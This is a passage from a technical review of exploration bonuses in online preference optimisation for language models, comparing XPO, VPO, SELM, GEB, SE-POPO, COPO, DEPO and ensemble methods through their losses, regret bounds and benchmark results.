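The learner doesn't have to enforce the constraint during training, because every policy is optimal for some reward function that satisfies it.

If π_cal is the reference model, VPO's loss is the same as XPO's except for the scale of α. VPO multiplies α by an average log-probability, while XPO multiplies it by the sum of the log-probabilities of all t reference responses. So α grows like √T in VPO's theorem and shrinks like 1/√T in XPO's, but after T rounds the bonus has a total weight of about β√T in both.

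The choice of π_cal matters a great deal. Take the common and the rare response again, with π_ref probabilities of 99% and 1% and β = 0.1, and consider two opposite reward functions. J⋆ depends on the calibration as follows:

| Reward function | J⋆ if π_cal = π_ref | J⋆ if π_cal returns each response half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Rare response better by 1 | 0.53 | 0.04 |
| Common response better by 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |

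Optimism favours the rare response when π_ref is the calibration policy, but the common response when the even mixture is. This is because J⋆ measures improvement over π_cal, and a policy can improve a lot on the even mixture by returning the common response more often. The reference model already returns that response almost every time, so a method can follow the principle of optimism exactly and still explore less than π_ref would. Cen and colleagues leave a closer analysis of the choice of calibration policy to future work.

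They also use the loss with its sign reversed for offline training. Training then favours reward functions with a low J⋆, and the added term pulls the policy towards π_cal. In an offline test on multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy fell significantly after 1,000 training steps, while the pessimistic version kept its accuracy.

### How SELM arrives at the same term

Zhang and colleagues begin with a simpler objective, the log-likelihood plus α times the highest reward of any response. They then replace the reward of a response y with its advantage over a response from π_ref and subtract the usual KL penalty. A constant added to all rewards cancels in the advantage, so using the advantage serves the same purpose as the calibration constraint. The best policy again has a closed form, and substituting it gives VPO's loss with π_cal = π_ref.

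According to their gradient formula, a gradient step on this term lowers the log-probability of responses sampled from the current policy. Each response is weighted by π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x), which equals exp(−r̂/β), where r̂ is the implicit reward, so the step pushes down responses with a low implicit reward the most.

The version of SELM used in the experiments differs considerably from the one in the theory. After each iteration, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next. The penalty therefore limits how far the model moves in a single iteration, and the bonus pushes it away from the previous iteration's model rather than the original. To form a pair, SELM generates one response, ranks it with the dataset's preferred and rejected responses, and keeps the best and worst of the three. If the new response ranks second, the pair contains no response from the model being trained.

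### Three guarantees for nearly the same loss

The losses are almost identical, but their guarantees are not. Cen and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in d fixed features with a parameter vector of length at most C. VPO's regret is then at most about

exp(2C + C/β) · √( C_cal · d · T ),

where C_cal is the largest value of π_cal(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The dependence on d looks better than in the usual d√T bound. However, the proof treats the class of reward functions as finite and leaves out the logarithm of its size, which is about d for linear rewards.

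The exponential dependence on 1/β comes from how VPO samples responses. It draws both from the current policy, so the labels control the reward error on that policy's responses. The proof also requires control of the error relative to the calibration policy, which it gets by multiplying by the largest possible ratio between the two policies' probabilities. This ratio is exponential in 1/β. XPO avoids this step by drawing one response from π_ref.

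The XPO paper describes SELM as having no guarantee on the number of comparisons, but Zhang and colleagues added one in a later version, using XPO's proof technique. It covers a modified algorithm that compares the current policy with π_ref. Its regret bound is about

e^M · √( d_G · log(|Π|/δ) · T ),

where d_G is a relative of the eluder dimension and M is an upper bound on |log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )|. This is the log-ratio itself, whereas V_max in XPO's theorem is the log-ratio multiplied by β. A log-ratio can be as large as the reward range divided by β, so the factor e^M can again be exponential in 1/β.

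| Method | Class covered by the guarantee | Factor that depends on β or the reward range | Its size in the two-response example at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | General policy class | (V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) | 10 |
| SELM, modified version | General policy class | e^M | 2 × 10^16 |
| VPO | Linear rewards | exp(2C + C/β) | 10^22 |

The last column uses the smallest constants that the example allows: R_max = 1, V_max = 0.375, M = 37.5 and C = ½. XPO has by far the strongest guarantee, but the large factors for the other two methods are upper bounds, so those methods may perform better than their guarantees.

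### The original experiments

Xie and colleagues tested XPO in 2024 on a fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B, using the pipeline, prompts and preference model from *RLHF Workflow*. They ran three iterations with large batches and sampled two responses per prompt. The baseline was the same procedure with α = 0, which makes it a form of iterative DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses against those of a fixed competitor, XPO had a length-controlled win rate of 29.35% and the baseline 27.33%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, XPO scored 27.2 and the baseline 24.9.

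They also warn that win rates can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs with different random seeds, which is more than either gain. After the first iteration, XPO was slightly behind, with 22.14% against 23.27% on AlpacaEval 2. Any benefit from exploration should be delayed, because the first policy trained with the bonus only starts to collect data in the second iteration. But a single run per method can't distinguish a delayed benefit from chance. The final policy was also trained with the bonus, so even a real gain could have come from the bonus's direct effect on that policy rather than from better data.

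The best-and-worst-of-eight heuristic in *RLHF Workflow* used four times as many generated responses as XPO. Its final model scored higher than XPO on AlpacaEval 2 (31.7%) but lower on Arena-Hard (23.1). Xie and colleagues called XPO "practical" in their 2024 preprint. In the version published at ICLR in 2025, they called it "simple" instead and presented the work as an initial theoretical step.

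Zhang and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations on prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 comparisons. A ranking model with 0.4 billion parameters supplied the new preferences. Cen and colleagues used a similar setup for Zephyr-7B and took their DPO baseline from the SELM paper.

| Method | Starting model | AlpacaEval 2 after three iterations | Iterative DPO after three iterations |
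|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 29.35% | 27.33% |
| SELM | Zephyr-7B | 24.25% | 22.19% |
| SELM | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 34.67% | 33.17% |
| VPO | Zephyr-7B | 22.15% | 22.19% |

VPO did best after its first iteration, with 22.53%, and ended level with DPO. On MT-Bench, which gives two-turn conversations a score out of 10, VPO and SELM both finished at 7.61 on Zephyr-7B, and DPO finished at 7.46.

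SELM's gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct is less clear than it looks in the table, because DPO had already reached 33.91% after two iterations. The Llama run also used α = 0.0001, and Zhang and colleagues found that SELM with this α behaved much like iterative DPO on Zephyr-7B. A large α made SELM less effective there. They tried four values for α and chose the one with the highest average reward on held-out prompts.

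Cen and colleagues also tested VPO on small simulated problems and on summarisation. In a simulated problem with ten responses and β = 1, a well-chosen α slightly increased regret during the first 100 iterations and reduced it later. For summarisation, they trained a small PaLM 2 model and used a larger one as the annotator. VPO's win rate against the starting model fluctuated more than Online DPO's but ended higher, and in direct comparisons with Online DPO, α = 0.1 did better than α = 0.01. The summarisation result is the most encouraging one for VPO, but it relied on training labels from a language model, as did all the other language-model experiments here that collected new preferences.

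VPO and SELM have closely related losses, and their Zephyr-7B runs used the same starting model, dataset, ranking model and tuned DPO settings. Their final AlpacaEval 2 scores still differ by 2.1 points. That difference is as large as SELM's gain over DPO, which is useful context for judging the size of these effects.

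## Do these loss terms favour uncertain responses?

XPO, VPO and SELM rely on an added loss term, rather than a measure of uncertainty, to steer the policy towards responses worth labelling. Li and colleagues argue that the theory behind such terms fails because the bonus either vanishes or pulls the policy back towards π_ref. They are right about the formula they analyse, but all three methods use a modified version of it.

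### How the bonus cancels

The formula is L(r) − α · J⋆(r) without a calibration constraint. For one prompt, J⋆(r) is β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all responses. Li and colleagues replace the reward with β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), as DPO does. Then

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = Σ π(y|x) = 1,

so the bonus is β log 1 = 0 for every policy. Only the DPO loss remains, and training gives the same policies with the bonus as without it.

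The full expression for the reward also contains β log Z(x). DPO can drop this term because it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, but here the dropped term is the bonus.

The bonus can't favour one policy over another, because we can make it as large as we like for any policy by adding the same constant to every reward, which doesn't change any predicted comparison. In the earlier example, the common and rare responses have π_ref probabilities of 99% and 1%, and β = 0.1. If both have reward 0, J⋆ is 0. Giving the rare response reward 1 instead raises J⋆ to 0.54, which would seem to favour exploring it, but adding 0.54 to both rewards has the same effect on J⋆, and adding 10 to both raises it to 10.

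Limiting rewards to between 0 and 1 makes the problem worse. J⋆ then reaches its maximum of 1 when both responses have reward 1, and the best policy for a constant reward is π_ref. If the rare response has reward 1 and the common one has reward 0, J⋆ falls to 0.54, but if the rewards are swapped, it falls only to 0.999. KL-UCB avoids this problem because it learns from numerical scores, which measure how good the common response is, whereas comparisons measure only the gap between the two responses.

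### Other penalties

Li and colleagues extend the argument to the α-divergences, a family of penalties that includes the usual KL divergence, the forward KL divergence (which averages over π_ref's responses instead of π's) and the Hellinger distance. (Their α is unrelated to the optimism weight.) After the same kind of substitution, the bonus for the forward KL divergence is, apart from constants, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π_ref. For the Hellinger distance, it is the average of √(π/π_ref).

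| Probability of the rare response under π | Bonus, usual KL | Bonus, forward KL | Bonus, Hellinger | XPO's bonus, relative to π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | −0.01 | 0.998 | 0.01 |
| 1% (same as π_ref) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | −0.64 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0 | −4.50 | 0.20 | 4.50 |

The forward KL and Hellinger bonuses are highest when the policy equals π_ref, so they discourage exploration. The forward KL bonus is exactly XPO's bonus with the opposite sign.

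However, this result depends on the baseline implied by the substitution. Adding a constant to all rewards for a prompt raises the bonus without changing the best policy under any of these penalties. With a different baseline, the preference for π_ref can disappear.

### Does the objection apply to VPO and XPO?

VPO's calibration constraint requires the average reward under π_cal to be zero. This answers the objection in theory because it rules out added constants. If π_cal is π_ref, the reference model's value is zero, because its average reward is zero and it incurs no penalty. The best policy must do at least as well, so J⋆ is never negative, and it is zero only when π_ref is already optimal. This reasoning works for every penalty in the family, although Li and colleagues say the earlier adaptations can't extend beyond the usual KL divergence.

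XPO and SELM avoid the problem too, because both measure reward relative to responses from π_ref.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the implemented losses work, and attribute this to "various adaptations and approximations". They object that VPO's implementation averages over rejected responses, whose average reward need not be zero. But Cen and colleagues point out that, for any fixed set of responses, subtracting a constant from the reward makes the average zero. A better objection is that the set of rejected responses changes with the labels, while VPO's theorem assumes a fixed calibration policy.

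### The General Exploratory Bonus

Li and colleagues propose a condition that a bonus B should satisfy:

∂/∂π_s(y|x) [ ∂B/∂π(y|x) ] < 0.

Here π_s describes how often the learner has sampled each response so far. The inner derivative measures how strongly the bonus pushes up the probability of a response, and the condition requires this push to be stronger for rarely sampled responses. In practice, π_ref replaces π_s.

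Their General Exploratory Bonus (GEB) is

B = β · E_ref[ u · f′(u) − f(u) ],

where f defines the penalty, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, and u is a positive function of π that the developer chooses. With the usual KL penalty, f(u) = u log u and the bracket is simply u. The push on a response is then proportional to π_ref · ∂u/∂π, and differentiating with respect to π_ref gives the condition

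∂u/∂π + π_ref · ∂²u/∂π∂π_ref < 0.

If u depends only on π, it satisfies the condition as long as it decreases as π rises. Setting u = 1 − log π gives the bonus in XPO and SELM, so both satisfy the condition. Li and colleagues also count VPO as a special case, but the left-hand side is exactly zero if π_cal is unrelated to π_ref.

Satisfying the condition doesn't guarantee exploration, because the derivative holds π fixed while π_ref varies, but training usually starts with π equal to π_ref. The last column below shows the initial change in the average of u per unit of probability moved from the common response to the rare one.

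| Choice of u | Initial change in the average of u |
|---|---|
| 2 − π | +0.98 |
| 1/π | −99 |
| 1 + arctanh(1 − π) | +0.49 |
| 1 − log π (XPO and SELM) | 0 |

The 1/π bonus satisfies the condition but initially makes the rare response rarer. It favours that response only once the response's probability exceeds 9%. The logarithmic bonus, when averaged over all reference responses, has no initial effect because its minimum is at π_ref.

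### What the experiments found

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 and a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for three iterations on UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model to supply the preferences. All runs included the usual KL penalty. The table gives win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts.

| Method | Mistral | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
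| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB, u = 2 − π | 81.00% | 74.34% |
| GEB, u = 1/π | 80.00% | 74.76% |
| GEB, u = 1 + arctanh(1 − π) | 79.71% | 74.98% |

On Llama-3-8B, XPO and VPO did worse than plain DPO. On Mistral, SELM did worse than DPO, and one version of GEB only tied with XPO.

Li and colleagues repeated the DPO and GEB runs five times. On Mistral, DPO averaged 77.5% and the three versions of GEB averaged between 79.6% and 80.6%. On Llama-3-8B, DPO averaged 72.9% and GEB between 73.9% and 74.6%. Standard deviations were around one point. Across both models and three penalties, 13 of the 18 comparisons between GEB and DPO had a p-value below 0.05. The gain over DPO is probably real, though small. However, they chose the best of several optimism weights for GEB, while DPO has no such weight to tune. They didn't report repeated runs for XPO, VPO or SELM, so the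 evidence that GEB beats other bonuses is much weaker.

The uncalibrated bonus did worse than no bonus in three of the four tests with other penalties, as the theory predicts. On Mistral with the forward KL penalty, for example, it won 47.5% of comparisons, against 51.1% without the bonus. But the usual KL penalty gave higher win rates than either alternative on both models, so there is little practical reason to switch penalties.

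Results on other tests of Llama-3-8B were mixed. The versions of GEB scored between 24.90% and 28.27% on AlpacaEval 2, with one scoring below DPO's 25.72%. On 500 mathematics problems, they solved between 68.4% and 71.0%, while DPO solved 67.6%.

In the last iteration, GEB sampled more responses with low probability under π_ref than DPO did, but its responses were about as diverse. The share of distinct three-word sequences was 63.5% for DPO and between 63.2% and 64.0% for GEB. GPT-4 rated the two methods' responses about equally coherent.

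Part of the gain may not come from exploration. GEB's main runs apply the bonus only to rejected responses, which lowers their probability more than DPO alone does. On Mistral, applying it to all responses lowered the best version's win rate from 81.00% to 79.78%, which removes nearly half of its lead over DPO. Li and colleagues justify the restriction by saying that rejected responses have low probability. But the bonus lowers the probability of the responses it averages over, so by that reasoning it would make responses that are already unlikely even less likely.

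### Harder mathematics

The largest improvement came from a test where good responses should be harder to find. Li and colleagues started with about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed the 5,000 that Qwen2.5-7B could solve within two attempts. They used a program to check the answers and trained on pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution. They measured pass@16, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among 16 attempts.

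GEB with u = 1/π averaged 62.75% over three test sets, compared with 56.94% for DPO. It scored 93.0% on MATH-500 (DPO scored 89.8%), 65.8% on OlympiadBench (57.8%), and 29.5% on AIME 2025 (23.2%). The other two versions of GEB averaged 61.87% and 62.26%.

This is better evidence for deliberate exploration than the chat results, but the filter doesn't select only problems with very rare solutions. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, there is a 64% chance that it fails both attempts and the problem stays in the set. Pass@16 also rewards varied attempts at test time, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the model found more solutions during training. The best version's bonus initially works against the rare response in the example above, so the derivative condition doesn't explain the ranking.

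They also constructed a problem with 1,000 possible actions, where the best one had a very low initial probability. Over 5,000 iterations of 32 comparisons each, DPO settled on a worse action, while all three versions of GEB found the best one. This shows that the bonus can help when the rare action is good.

### Rare responses and uncertain rewards

A response can be rare because it is bad. Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the reference model answers "banana banana banana" once in a million draws. If annotators have already rejected 99 similar nonsense responses to other prompts, a reward model should be confident about this one too. Comparing "Canberra." with "Canberra, although many people guess Sydney." might be more useful, because the reference model could give both often without anyone having checked whether people like the extra remark.

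With λ = 1 and separate features for the nonsense and the extra remark, the elliptical width is 0.1 for the nonsense and 1 for the remark. A label provides about 0.01 bits of information when the nonsense loses the comparison 99.9% of the time, and a full bit when the pair is evenly matched. A bonus based on rarity favours the nonsense instead, because it lowers the probability of both common answers but not that of the nonsense.

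Rarity and uncertainty coincide if a label on one response gives no information about any other. In that case, a response that the learner has rarely sampled has few labels, so a bonus based on rarity behaves like a count bonus. This justification no longer holds once the reward model generalises. If rarity is measured under π_ref instead of π_s, a response can also still count as rare after a thousand comparisons.

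In theory, the DPO part of the loss provides the missing information. A policy that preferred nonsense by an implicit reward gap of 5 would incur a loss of about 5 on each of the 99 comparisons that nonsense lost, and a small bonus couldn't offset that. XPO's guarantee relies on exact minimisation to make this trade-off. In practice, developers take a limited number of gradient steps, and the probability removed from common responses goes wherever those steps happen to move it.

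These loss terms may partly encourage longer responses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the group behind PbOP) found in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that XPO's responses on AlpacaEval 2 were about 4% longer than DPO's. They attribute the difference to the exploration term, which a model can satisfy by writing more. A longer response usually has a lower probability, but its reward isn't necessarily more uncertain.

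### When every comparison has the same winner

Chen and colleagues mainly address a different weakness, which is that the number of labels XPO needs grows exponentially with the reward range. They attribute this to the choice of opponent, because the learner gains little information from a comparison whose result is predictable in advance.

For example, suppose a response from π_ref has reward 0, and the learner must determine which of two better responses has reward 5 and which has reward 6. These beat the reference response 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, respectively. The learner needs about 4,100 labels in total to separate those win rates by two standard errors, but only about 15 if it compares the two better responses directly, because the one with reward 6 wins 73% of the time.

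XPO's opponent is always π_ref. Chen and colleagues instead replace the opponent during training to avoid the exponential dependence that Xie and colleagues considered inherent in the Bradley–Terry model.

Their basic algorithm, POPO (Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization), compares the current policy with a fixed policy called the sampler. It minimises

L_DPO(π) − α · E[ σ( r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) ) ],

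where r̂ is the policy's implicit reward, y comes from π and y′ comes from the sampler. The added term is the policy's predicted win rate against the sampler. It depends only on a difference in reward, so it needs no calibration.

The full algorithm, SE-POPO, runs POPO repeatedly, using the final policy from each stage as the sampler for the next. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 10, each policy always returns the same response, and the first sampler's response has reward 0. If each stage gets within 10 percentage points of the best possible win rate against its sampler, the first stage's policy wins at least about 90% of comparisons, so its reward is at least log 9, or about 2.2. The next stage then guarantees a reward of about 4.4, and the following ones 6.5, 8.4 and 9.4. If every stage used the original sampler, the same accuracy would never guarantee more than 2.2.

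The proof needs about R_max stages. In the last one, the sampler is good enough that the policy rarely beats it by more than 1 in reward. Chen and colleagues show that the remaining reward shortfall is then at most 20 · R_max times the shortfall in win rate. To come within ε of the highest possible reward, SE-POPO needs about

d · R_max^7 · log(|R|/δ) / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. When R_max rises from 5 to 10, R_max^7 grows by a factor of 128, while the corresponding factor for XPO, e^(4·R_max), grows by about 490 million.

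This theorem has stronger assumptions than XPO's. The win probabilities must be linear in d known features of the prompt and both responses, which they normally aren't when the logistic function converts a linear reward into a probability. A more general version replaces d with a quantity related to the eluder dimension. If that quantity grows exponentially with the reward range, the bound does too. The known upper bound on the eluder dimension for Bradley–Terry win probabilities with linear rewards contains κ², so the theorem doesn't settle the question for that case. The theorem also requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T.

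### From SE-POPO's theory to its experiments

Each gradient step on POPO's full loss requires new responses from the current policy, though no new labels. Chen and colleagues found this too slow and dropped the part that depends on y, which leaves a bonus equal to the average of σ(−r̂(x, y′)) over the sampler's responses. This bonus differs from the original by at most β/2 times a KL divergence, so POPO's guarantee still holds when β is small enough. Unlike XPO's bonus, it can't exceed 1.

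The experiments used the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, UltraFeedback prompts and three iterations with β = 0.1. A reward model supplied the preferences.

| Measure after three iterations | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on held-out prompts, training judge | 72.37% | 73.01% | 73.33% |
| Win rate on AlpacaEval prompts, training judge | 91.30% | 91.80% | 92.42% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.10% | 38.23% | 40.12% |
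| MT-Bench | 8.28 | 8.21 | 8.39 |

SE-POPO did best on all four measures. Its largest lead was on AlpacaEval 2, but Chen and colleagues chose the optimism weights by performance on AlpacaEval. They consider the tests that use the training judge more relevant, since the same people would normally provide feedback during training and evaluation. On held-out prompts with that judge, SE-POPO led DPO by less than one point and XPO by 0.32 points.

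XPO beat DPO by 0.6 points on held-out prompts here, but lost by 0.7 points in Li and colleagues' experiments, which used the same type of starting model and prompts. The two groups used different reward models as judges, and neither reported repeated runs for XPO. Differences this small don't establish which method is better.

The comparison also doesn't test the changing opponent. All three methods drew both responses from the current model, so only the added terms differed.

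A separate experiment with DPO did vary the opponent, taking the second response from either the current model or π_ref. After two iterations, the win rate against the starting model was about 87% in both cases. After three, it was 91.2% with the current model and 89.4% with π_ref. Chen and colleagues also report that rewards improved much less between the second and third iterations when π_ref supplied the opponent. (Their table lists average rewards of −2.63 for the current model and −0.02 for π_ref, but these appear to be swapped, since the main results give −0.02 for ordinary DPO.) A stronger opponent therefore seems to make labels more useful, even without an exploration bonus.

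## Can uncertainty estimates from the model itself replace the missing bonus?

A bonus based on rarity can't distinguish an unexplored response from one that annotators have effectively rejected many times. Several groups have therefore returned to the older bonuses and estimated the missing counts or widths from a language model's internal activations or from disagreement between reward models. Their results are the best evidence that the tabular and linear methods transfer to language models in some form.

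### Counts from coin flips

Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, add a count bonus to the DPO loss. Their method, COPO, maximises

−L_DPO(π) + α · E[ 1/√(N(x, y) + λ) ],

where y comes from the policy in training and N(x, y) estimates how often similar responses have appeared.

Exact counts would nearly always be zero, so a small network estimates them using a 2023 method by Lobel and colleagues. Each time a response appears in the data, the method draws a list of random coin flips, each +1 or −1. The network receives the language model's last hidden state for that response (the vector from which the model would predict the next token) and learns to predict the list by least squares. If the same response appears m times, with a new list each time, the best prediction is the average of the m lists. An average of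 m coin flips has an expected square of 1/m, so the mean square of the network's outputs estimates 1/N.

Similar hidden states tend to produce similar outputs, so the network can count responses that differ only in wording as repeats. After 99 rejected pieces of nonsense, "banana banana banana" could have a high count even though π_ref rarely produces it. How much two responses must have in common to be counted together depends on the network. One large enough to memorise every list would give each past response a count of 1. COPO's network has only two hidden layers, with 32 and 20 units. Its training loss doesn't constrain the output for unfamiliar responses, so they won't necessarily get a low count.

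Bai and colleagues prove that an elliptical bonus achieves regret proportional to √T when the reward is linear in known, fixed features. They derive the count formula by giving every response its own feature, but this step suits data on single responses better than comparison data. Suppose annotators compare two responses 100 times, with λ = 1. The width of the pair falls to 0.10, but the width of each response on its own is still 0.71, because comparisons don't measure the reward level the two share. The count formula gives 0.10 for each response, which is a reasonable approximation of the pair's width but doesn't follow from the theorem.

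The experiments used SELM's set-up. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | Iteration | DPO | SELM | COPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 1 | 20.53% | 20.52% | 26.43% |
| Zephyr-7B | 3 | 22.19% | 24.25% | 26.91% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1 | 30.89% | 31.09% | 33.68% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3 | 33.17% | 34.67% | 35.54% |

COPO's lead over DPO is larger after the first iteration than after the third. In the first iteration, every method samples from the same starting model, so the early lead must come from the bonus's direct effect on training or from differences in set-up, not from better data. The DPO and SELM scores match those in the SELM paper to the second decimal, so Bai and colleagues probably reused them.

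Without the correction for length, COPO had a lower win rate than SELM on Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32.94% against 34.78%). On Zephyr-7B, its responses grew about 5% longer in the last iteration, while its length-controlled win rate fell from 27.21% to 26.91%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the bonus encouraged the extra length, because longer responses can look novel.

### An elliptical bonus on a frozen network

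Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, restore the elliptical bonus itself. (They are not the group behind SELM.) Their method, DEPO, averages the last-layer hidden states of the frozen reference model over a response's tokens, and a fixed random projection reduces the result to 512 features, φ(x, y). With ψ = φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′), the bonus for a pair is

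b = γ_t · √(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where V = λI + Σ ψ_i ψ_iᵀ.

DEPO adds b to the reward gap in POPO's exploration term, which becomes α · E[ σ( r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y′) + b ) ].

Freezing the network keeps V from going out of date, but it does nothing to make the reward linear in φ. The guarantee assumes exactly that. If the true parameter vector has length at most S, the regret, measured in win probability, is at most about

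√T · log(|R|/δ) + e^(O(S)) · d√T,

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions. The exponential factor comes from the slope of the logistic function, as κ did in earlier bounds. Even without it, d√T is smaller than T only after 262,000 rounds when d = 512.

A second bound, meant to be tighter when the comparisons are varied, can improve on the first by logarithmic factors at most. It assumes that the average of ψψᵀ is at least ν in every direction, and it replaces the factor d√T with √(dT/ν) + √d/ν². Since ψ has length at most 1 and has to cover d directions, ν can't exceed 1/d, so the first term is at least d√T.

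The experiments replace the theoretical radius with 0.02 divided by the median width of past pairs. A typical pair therefore has a bonus of about 0.02 no matter how many labels the learner has collected, whereas a true confidence bonus would shrink with more labels. Adding 0.02 to a reward gap changes the predicted win probability by at most half a percentage point.

The effect on training is also small. The practical loss applies the exploration term only to past pairs, to avoid sampling new responses at every gradient step. These pairs' bonuses are constant during an update, so they only change the weight of each pair's exploration term, by at most about 2% for a typical pair.

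DEPO nevertheless did best in a test with the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and three iterations:

| Measure | DPO | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 36.14% | 38.23% | 40.13% | 41.56% |
| Held-out prompts, training judge | 72.5% | 72.9% | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Easy programming problems solved | 57.6% | 58.4% | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Medium programming problems solved | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 18.8% |

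(The programming tests used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with preferences based on how many test cases each program passed.) On held-out prompts, the choice of α mattered as much as the choice of method. The lowest α tried, a tenth of the chosen value, gave 72.2%, and the highest, twice the chosen value, gave 72.4%, both level with DPO.

A 2% change in weights is unlikely to explain DEPO's lead of almost four points over POPO on programming. Another difference is that the DEPO loss, as printed, raises the probability of the second response in each past pair, while POPO's lowers it, though this could be a misprint. Zhang, Tang and colleagues also report that DEPO's comparisons have an effective dimension of 81% of the maximum, and that ten directions hold 59% of their total variation. With 512 features, these figures can't both be right, because ten directions holding 59% of the variation would limit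 the effective dimension to about 6% of the maximum.

### Picking varied responses from a batch

DEPO took its features from Tuyls and colleagues, who use them on problems whose answers a program can check. Their method, RepExp, samples many responses and picks one at random. It then repeatedly adds the response with the largest elliptical bonus relative to those already picked. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the number of checks needed to find a correct answer by more than 50% on four of five test sets. The largest gain was in protein design, where RepExp needed 6.7 checks on average to find a plausible sequence and random selection needed 240. Software scores replaced laboratory tests in these checks.

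The benefit depends on how good the features are. The weakest models gained nothing or did worse, while the strongest nearly always improved. RepExp also failed to help on responses sampled at high temperature. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that incoherent responses look novel without being any more likely to be correct.

They also added the bonus to the reward during training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a problem and scores each relative to the group's average. After this training, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct solved as many AIME 2024 problems within 80 attempts as it did within 256 after ordinary GRPO. But V keeps nothing from earlier batches, so a response the model has already tried a thousand times still earns a large bonus if it differs from the others in its batch. The bonus therefore rewards variety within a batch and doesn't measure what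 past data leave uncertain.

None of these experiments used human preferences. Tuyls and colleagues leave training without checkable answers to future work and mention the risk that a model would exploit errors in the reward.

### Disagreement between reward models

An ensemble can estimate uncertainty without assuming linear rewards. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) used an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input. Different values of that input give different plausible reward functions, and their spread indicates how uncertain the reward is. Double Thompson sampling draws two of these functions and picks the best candidate response under each, much as dueling posterior sampling does in tabular problems. This method reached high performance with far fewer labels than passive exploration. However, the experiment trained only the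 reward model and kept the language model fixed, so it did not test what happens when the policy changes too.

Asghari and colleagues train both. Their reward model has 100 ensemble members on top of a shared network. Each member is the sum of two small networks, one that keeps its random initial weights and one that learns from the labels. Where there are labels, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one. Elsewhere the random networks still differ, so the members disagree. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the number of parameters.

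The algorithm samples sixteen responses for each prompt and sends the annotator the pair with the largest variance in the members' predicted win probabilities.

Measuring disagreement in probabilities instead of reward gaps avoids comparisons with a predictable winner. Suppose half of the ensemble members estimate a pair's reward gap as 5 and the other half as 9. They disagree strongly about the reward but predict win rates of 99.3% and 99.99%, so a label would barely help show which half is right. If the estimates were −1 and 1, the predicted win rates would be 27% and 73%, and the algorithm would choose this pair instead. This avoids the flat part of the logistic function, which causes the κ in the regret bounds.

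The rule can choose two poor responses if the result of comparing them is uncertain, so it isn't optimistic. The model also chooses each token from its five most likely ones, so it never generates a candidate that needs any other token. The ensemble makes good use of labels but relies on passive exploration to find rare responses. Asghari and colleagues prove no regret bound.

### How much data does the ensemble save?

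With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method performed as well as offline training with 200,000. Exploration accounts for only part of this saving. The method also updates the reward model and the policy after every batch, and adds a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to the signal that trains the policy. Without the nudge, performance collapsed partway through training unless the developers slowed learning down.

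The fairest control is the online variant, which has the same updates and the same nudge but chooses at random which two of the sixteen responses to send. It also did much better than offline training. The full method did better still, and only that further gain is attributable to uncertainty estimates.

The projected 1,000-fold saving comes from extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

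w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b),

choosing a and b separately for the two methods. According to these curves, the full method with one million labels would match offline training with one billion. That is 5,000 times as many labels as the offline run used.

The projection is very sensitive to the exponent b. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at one million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline training. If b were 1.8 times as large, the saving at one million labels would be about 230-fold, and if the exponents were equal, it would stay at 10-fold.

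The curve also assumes that both methods approach a win rate of 100%. Offline training might level off well below that because all its comparisons come from the starting model, in which case the true saving would be larger than projected. If the full method levelled off first, the saving would be smaller. The same simulated rater provided the training labels and the judgments behind the final win rates, so none of these figures measures performance with human annotators.

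### Networks wide enough to be linear

Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, prove a regret bound for a neural network that learns from comparisons. Their algorithm NDB-UCB trains the network on past labels and chooses the response with the highest predicted reward, y₁. Its second choice is optimistic:

y₂ = the response y that maximises h(y) + γ_t · w(y, y₁),

where h is the network's prediction and w is the elliptical width of the pair. The features in w are the gradients of the network's output with respect to all its weights, computed at the random initial weights. They stay fixed because the learner never recomputes them.

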